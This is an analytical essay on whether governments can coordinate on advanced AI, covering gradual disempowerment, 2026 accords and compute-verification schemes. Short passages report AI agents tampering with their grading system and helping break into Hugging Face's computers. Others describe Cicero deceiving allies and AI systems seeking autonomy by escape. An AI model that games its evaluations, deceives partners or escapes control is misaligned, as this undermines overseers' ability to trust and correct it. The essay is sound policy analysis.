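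Oil states offer a partial test of the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, since their rulers can live on oil income instead of taxing people's work. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that there may have been no such effect before the 1970s, but find a pronounced one since about 1980. They argue that the effect appeared because governments in developing countries gained control of profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. This fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because oil seems to have hindered democracy only once rulers received the money.

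Norway, the usual counterexample, stayed a democracy and saves its oil revenue in a public fund, as *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its people could decide what happened to the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws a similar lesson and proposes taxing the use of AI models before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper goes too far in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both states give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, which suggests that people could remain comfortable after losing their bargaining power.

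*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that governments may stop serving most citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power. It argues that people would still own companies and land, and could tax whatever AI systems earned. If AI did what its owners wanted, a few officials and shareholders would more likely gain extreme power. They would deal with each other repeatedly and have reliable AI advice, so they could agree to avoid competition that would make them lose control. The reply is persuasive about who would lose power first, but it offers the rest little reassurance, because property is worth something only while a state protects it, and repeated dealings don't restrain a leader who expects a lasting advantage.

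Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline describe how one harm worsens the next but leave out how people who see the harm might organise to stop it. Strikes, protests and elections have often changed how societies used a technology. But people whose work nobody needs can achieve little by striking, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a dictator could put down uprisings with drones and robots that never refuse an order. Citizens therefore have the most influence over AI while governments still depend on them.

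Some people would not regret the loss. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, compared humanity's position to that of the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution in a way that most people don't think made the world worse. The comparison doesn't establish whether humans would be as safe under AI systems as former aristocrats were among other humans.

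### Months against generations

The institutions described in earlier sections grew out of failures that other societies survived and could learn from. Even the quicker successes took years. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, racing labs need only 18 months to surpass human scientists.

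AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Companies can also run many AI agents on one problem at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 on a famous problem in mathematics. This evidence makes it risky to plan on having decades, though it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

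Speed also matters for enforcement. If a breach stays hidden for k rounds, a cheat earns T in all of them, and the earlier condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs and a δ of 0.9, an agreement survives if inspectors discover a breach within six rounds, but not if they need seven. If each round is one generation of AI models and inspectors take a year to discover a breach, the agreement survives when a new generation appears every three months, because the cheat gains only four rounds. It fails when one appears every month, because the cheat gains twelve. An inspection system that works today could therefore fail if AI development sped up, even if inspections took no longer.

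People may also stop making the decisions that an agreement is supposed to govern. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how companies and armies that wait for human approval fall behind those that let AI decide, until AI can no longer be removed without great losses. A government might then sincerely promise to keep officials in charge, but find that keeping the promise would do too much damage.

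There are two reasons to hope that institutions could keep up. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can study slow harms as they appear and use AI to respond to them, which they could not do with a sudden seizure of power. Jedlička adds that societies react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Alarm about AI could therefore lead institutions to make new rules before a disaster, which most past institutions did not do. It could also cause panic, or a political fight that makes agreement harder.

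### Can a copy have a reputation?

Reputation and punishment work on parties that persist over time and have something to lose, as people and companies usually do. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may not fit this description, because it may run as thousands of copies at once and its developer can retrain it overnight.

Copying makes reputation more useful in one respect. If a thousand agents run the same model, we can learn a good deal about the others from how one behaves, whereas one merchant's dishonesty tells us little about the next merchant. Retraining makes reputation less useful, because a model may no longer behave as it did when it earned its record. An owner could also retire an agent with a bad record and release it again under another name. Deleting one copy is hardly a punishment if all the others keep running.

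Software can respond to the incentives that sustain cooperation among people. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied simple programs that learn by trial and error. The earlier rule for reputation held for them too, except that patience also counted. Helping partners in good standing was stable if

δ × (chance of seeing a partner's reputation) > c/b,

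where c is again the cost of helping and b the benefit. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, programs with a δ of 0.9 need to see their partners' reputations in more than 37% of meetings. Each of these programs, however, kept its own identity and record, which is what real agents may lack.

Lo and Zhao ask when competition among AI systems would favour those that help people. In their model, copies of an AI system run the same underlying software, so one fault can disable them all, and people then choose which systems to restore. Helping people uses resources that a system could have used to multiply, but it works as insurance against such a failure. Helpfulness spreads only if people can tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones and the systems cannot restore themselves. Telling them apart takes effort and benefits everyone, so each person would like others to do it, which is another case of the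 second-order free rider problem.

In the same model, severe penalties can backfire when the tests are poor, because systems that only look helpful then do better than systems that are helpful. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI capability test with about 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, and about 700 helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent that has learned to evade a test might look trustworthy to every later partner who relies on the result.

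Several proposals would give agents a more lasting identity. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would let others look up which AI system they were dealing with and whether it had caused incidents. That would help link a new copy to an old record, as long as somebody stopped owners from changing the identifier.

Another approach is to hold the people behind the agent liable, since they can pay damages and can't be copied as an agent can. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, so makers can owe compensation for a defect even without proof of negligence. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Such liability gives companies a reason to supervise their agents, but it is weaker when an agent acts across borders or its owner can't pay for the damage.

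The most radical proposals would make the AI agent itself a legal party. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, and critics objected that manufacturers could use it to escape responsibility. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, because an AI system that could gain by trade would have something to lose by attacking people. *Consider granting AIs freedom* expects AI systems with goals of their own to seek autonomy, either by escaping or by asking for such rights.

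Legal rights for AI systems might make conflict less attractive at first, but in Lo and Zhao's model they could later weaken an AI system's reason to cooperate. A system with its own money could buy computers and pay for its own repairs. It would then depend less on human goodwill, which was its main reason to help people.

### What AI can add to an agreement

AI can also make cooperation easier, and the best-demonstrated way is by reducing the work of monitoring. In 2024 Fernando Paolo and colleagues used AI to search satellite images of coastal waters and found that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. No coastguard could have examined so many images by hand. But much of what an AI developer does, unlike the movement of fishing boats, cannot be seen from space.

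In trials, AI has helped people find wording they can agree on. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a language model draft joint statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Han and colleagues describe an experiment in which even a few simple bots that acted at random made people better at coordinating in a network. None of the participants had an army or a large company to protect, so the results are weak evidence of how AI would affect talks between rival governments.

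AI has shown both promise and danger as a negotiator. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league of *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players form alliances and often betray them. Meta had trained Cicero to be largely honest, but other researchers later showed that it had misled its allies and broken promises. A government would have good reason to distrust offers from a rival that used such a negotiator.

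Ways of using AI to make commitments credible are still mostly proposals. Game theorists have shown that two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own, so changing the code to cheat brings no benefit. Modern AI models are much harder to read, and a government that let a rival inspect one model could secretly run another. In another proposal, an AI inspector might examine a rival's data centre, report only whether the rival had kept to the agreed limit, and then be erased along with everything else it had seen. Both sides would first have to trust the inspector and the computer it ran on, and neither could safely leave the other to build them.

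The same tools can help people who want to cheat. AI that finds irregularities in a company's records can also produce false records that contain none, and AI that helps people agree can push them towards what its owner wants. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that conversations with AI can change voters' preferences, and warns that people may not feel bound by a consensus they did not work out themselves. It recommends that AI offer several options instead of one and that people check whatever it writes.

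Easier monitoring also risks repression. A government that agreed to let AI monitor its data centres would have to build or buy software that it could also use to watch journalists and protesters. If it spied on them, it would have even less need to bargain with its public.

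## What coordination on AI exists, and can breaches be detected and punished?

As of the end of 2026, no binding international agreement limits how powerful an AI model may be or how fast a developer may build it. Governments and companies have instead made pledges and opened talks, mostly since September.

| Arrangement | Main promise | Who checks | What a breach costs | Older mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
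| White House accord (September) | Internal controls and outside audits | Outside evaluators and company boards | Nothing stated | Reputation |
| Paris Call (November) | Shared tests, incident alerts, means of shutting models down | National authorities, and outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Nothing stated | Norms and reputation |
| UN Secretary-General's call (November) | A global framework within a year | Independent overseers, if governments create them | Nothing yet | Formal rules for every state |
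| San Francisco Declaration (November) | Joint protection of AI supply chains | Working groups of members | No penalty announced | Alliance against an outside rival |
| US-China talks (since May) | A safety channel, and humans involved in military decisions | Nobody | Perhaps the talks themselves | Direct reciprocity |
| Anthropic's delay (November) | At least six weeks before training the next model | Nobody outside the company | Embarrassment | Reciprocity, with one side going first |

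### Promises without penalties

On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026).

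How well the auditors work depends largely on whom they answer to. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed them but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. Studies of village commons support his view, because monitors there made the clearest difference when they answered to the people who depended on the resource. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If auditors reported to that board, the accord would have a monitor outside the companies, but still no penalty for breaking it.

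The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a wider membership and a longer text. On its first day, 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain added, and nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut their models down, even during training and internal use, when outsiders know least about them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which an engineer could use to report that a company skipped a safety test.

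The Paris Call sets no deadlines, and it asks for outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Barrett's model suggests that an agreement can attract members by asking little of them, but the Paris Call asks little and still did not attract the two governments that matter most.

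Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline is ambitious. The international atomic agency that President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 did not exist until 1957, even though it had no power to stop any state from building a bomb.

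The San Francisco Declaration covers the supply chains behind AI. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Early reports counted nine. The signatories agreed to identify infrastructure that China could interfere with and to protect technology that could give other states a military advantage, according to *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

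These governments could also help to trace chips for a wider AI agreement. But Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, are not among them, though an American official expected the Dutch to join. Any worthwhile limit on AI would also have to include a country that the declaration treats as an adversary. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an exclusive small circle.

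The American and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026. After the May summit, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington issued no matching statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). In September the leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes plans to discuss how each country would notify the other of incidents. Such notices need little enforcement, because a country that loses control of an AI system may need its rival's help to stop it.

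Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports a broader understanding on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

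Anthropic has slowed down without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment (making models do what people intend). It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

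A unilateral pause can still lead to a wider agreement. In June 1963 President Kennedy said the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same, and by August it had signed a test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain. An earlier pause had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. But nuclear explosions in the atmosphere leave traces that other countries can detect from far away, whereas a rival has no such way to confirm that Anthropic has postponed a training run.

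### When caution looks like a cartel

Companies that want to slow AI development together also face a legal risk. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

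American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement, because a company may lawfully slow down on its own after seeing a rival do so. But even an unsuccessful suit could discourage companies from discussing limits. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

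Antitrust law restricts agreements between companies for good reason, since companies could use safety as an excuse to raise prices or keep out newcomers. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government could also set the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The Defense Production Act also lets the government supervise voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. In Ostrom's terms, developers can't govern their own commons until the state recognises their right to make rules, and it should do so only if it supervises them.

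### What inspectors could check

When Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both want an agreement but still refuse it because neither can be sure the other will comply.

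Chinese and Western researchers addressed this problem together in November. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims that others can check. One such claim could be that a country has kept to a limit on training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute limits as a stand-in for safety because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a country had kept to the limit without knowing whether its models were safe.

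Verification of a compute limit would have four steps:

1. Each country declares its large data centres, the chips in each and the training runs it plans.
2. The others look for data centres and chips missing from the declaration.
3. Inspectors or monitoring devices check what the declared chips are doing.
4. If something doesn't fit, the other side can ask for an explanation or an inspection at short notice.

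Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. Suppose each run is limited to 10²⁷ calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. A run at the limit would take 100,000 of these chips about 290 days and draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would draw only 14 megawatts, but it would need almost eight years to finish the run. Newer chips are faster, so inspectors would have to count each type separately.

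*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to find unauthorised AI training or data centres, grouped by what each method requires. Some need little or no help from the suspected country. Satellites, for example, can spot large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, though from above a data centre that trains AI can look much like one that stores photographs or serves customers. Inspections need the country's permission, and tracking devices on chips need rules about hardware.

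Inspectors therefore have to learn what the chips inside are doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes taps on the network that record data moving between chips. The operator first has to commit to these records, for example by handing over a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. Inspectors then pick samples at random and check them on computers that have no outside connection. If 1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, the chance of finding at least one violation in n samples is

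1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 300 samples the chance is 95%, however many records there are. Random sampling can't catch work that nobody recorded, so inspectors also need to know that the taps cover every chip. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists power monitors among the supporting tools. The monitors could show that a building uses more electricity than its recorded work requires.

Inspectors who can see everything might steal a company's methods or learn where an attack would do the most damage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security. It also notes that proving something did not happen is harder than proving it did. Part of the solution may be software that runs an agreed check on private data and reveals only the result, as Lawfare explains. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*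 would install special-purpose devices in data centres and build another data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse the evidence.

Shih and colleagues sort such methods into three complementary approaches: oversight, such as an auditor reading a company's records; proof, such as a calculation that inspectors can repeat; and infrastructure, such as a network tap. Each has different weaknesses. An auditor can be deceived about what a chip did, and a tap doesn't show why a company did it, so a country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. But Shih and colleagues caution that some methods are more mature than others, and they want the two countries to develop them in ways that both can trust.

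Past inspections give some reason for hope. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit chemical plants while protecting commercial secrets. International nuclear inspectors also work alongside national agencies in China, which *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests as a precedent for AI. The same article warns that many Chinese regulators lack the independence or power to uphold even national law consistently. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that only after substantial preparation could the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips become no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. It recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to.

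Some gaps in verification will remain. An inspector can count chips but can't see a better training method in a researcher's notes. Chips sold before the agreement may be missing from any register, and a developer could spread a training run over several small sites, though slower connections would make it less efficient. Weapons are even harder to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile military devices, because armies do not let rivals examine them. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is therefore among the hardest for either side to check.

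### A harvest that lasts for years

Early states taxed cereals because officials could see, measure and store them. Advanced chips have some of the same advantages. Large training runs need great numbers of them, and a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs more than a tonne. Few factories can make them, so governments can count them at the source. Software is harder to track, like cassava, which tax collectors had to dig up. A finished model fits on a few disks, and anyone who copies it can avoid the training run.

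Chips also differ from grain in ways that make them harder for a government to control. A ruler who missed one harvest could tax the next, but an inspector who starts counting chips now has already missed millions that will work for years. Chips are small enough to smuggle, too. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

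Improving efficiency is the larger problem. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls to an eighth in two years, and the secret data centre in the example would need one year instead of eight. The grain needed to feed a family never fell like this. Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but each cut would cover more companies and universities and require more inspectors. Controlling chips can probably give governments several years of oversight over the largest developers, but it is not a permanent solution.

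### What could a breach cost?

Export controls are the strongest penalty in use today. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, the United States extended its controls on AI chips to overseas data centres. Advanced chips now require a licence in centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power.

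The controls clearly hurt China, but they can deter a breach only if the United States offers to relax them for as long as China keeps an agreement. Rented computing power would suit such an offer better than chips, because a supplier can end a rental but can't take back a chip it has sold, but the new rule restricts such rentals.

Regulators of a large market can penalize developers wherever they are based. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that break its rules for general-purpose models, and officials can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This works like the merchants' boycott of a known cheat, as long as the developer wants European customers. It is a much weaker threat to a company that keeps its most capable model for its own research.

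Liability has more influence on a company's own decisions, but not enough to deter the worst harms. Consider a company worth $1 trillion that takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, though the law caps what they owe. In the Paris Call, governments recognise the need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they leave the rules for later.

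None of these penalties would stop a great power that expected a lasting advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterring such a state with the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would spy on the project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack the data centres. The three argue that states already have good reason to expect this, so none should find it worthwhile to try for dominance. They want governments to agree on how such a conflict would escalate and to build large data centres away from cities.

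Sabotage could help deter breaches even if it sometimes failed. In the earlier example, a party broke an agreement if it saw more than a 20% chance of winning an advantage worth 10 a round. If rivals could stop half of such attempts, that threshold would rise to 40%.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough. In 2025 David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that states would need warning signs they could recognise early enough to act on. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded, using uncertain intelligence. The victim might also mistake the sabotage for the start of a war. A cyberattack that became public in 2010 destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium.

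The threat of sabotage also makes verification harder. A country that declares its data centres gives its rival a list of targets, and one that fears an attack has reason to spread its chips out or put them underground, which would make them harder for inspectors to count. The threat may discourage leaders from trying to dominate the world, but it is too dangerous and unreliable to be the main way to enforce a treaty.

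### Is a binding agreement within reach?

One reason for optimism is that few governments and suppliers would have to take part. The biggest training runs are still large enough to find, and a partial inspection system could begin with declarations and network taps before every device is ready. Vance's objection was about Chinese compliance, so better verification might answer it. Political positions can also change quickly. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in November 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had resisted for decades. Three quarters of Americans think AI companies have not done enough to prevent major harm, according to a September poll cited by The News International. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

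Sceptics can reply that the leaders have held three summits without agreeing to limit anything. Mills reports that in September Trump wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". A treaty would also need the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, and a later president might withdraw from it without the Senate's consent. China has reasons to wait too, since analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by InternetUA, think it could lead the world in developing large language models by 2030. If China expects to overtake the United States, it will not want to freeze its present position, nor will the United States want to share chips if it fears losing its lead. Each improvement in training methods also makes a limit on compute harder to enforce, and nobody has yet tested the proposed inspection system between hostile states.

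The sceptics have the better case on a binding limit to frontier training in the next year or two. Their case is much weaker against an agreement to report serious incidents and declare the largest data centres, because neither measure would force a country to give up its position in the race. Such an agreement would also let the two governments test monitoring equipment while a mistake would do them little harm. They could begin with one data centre in each country, running models that neither side considers secret.
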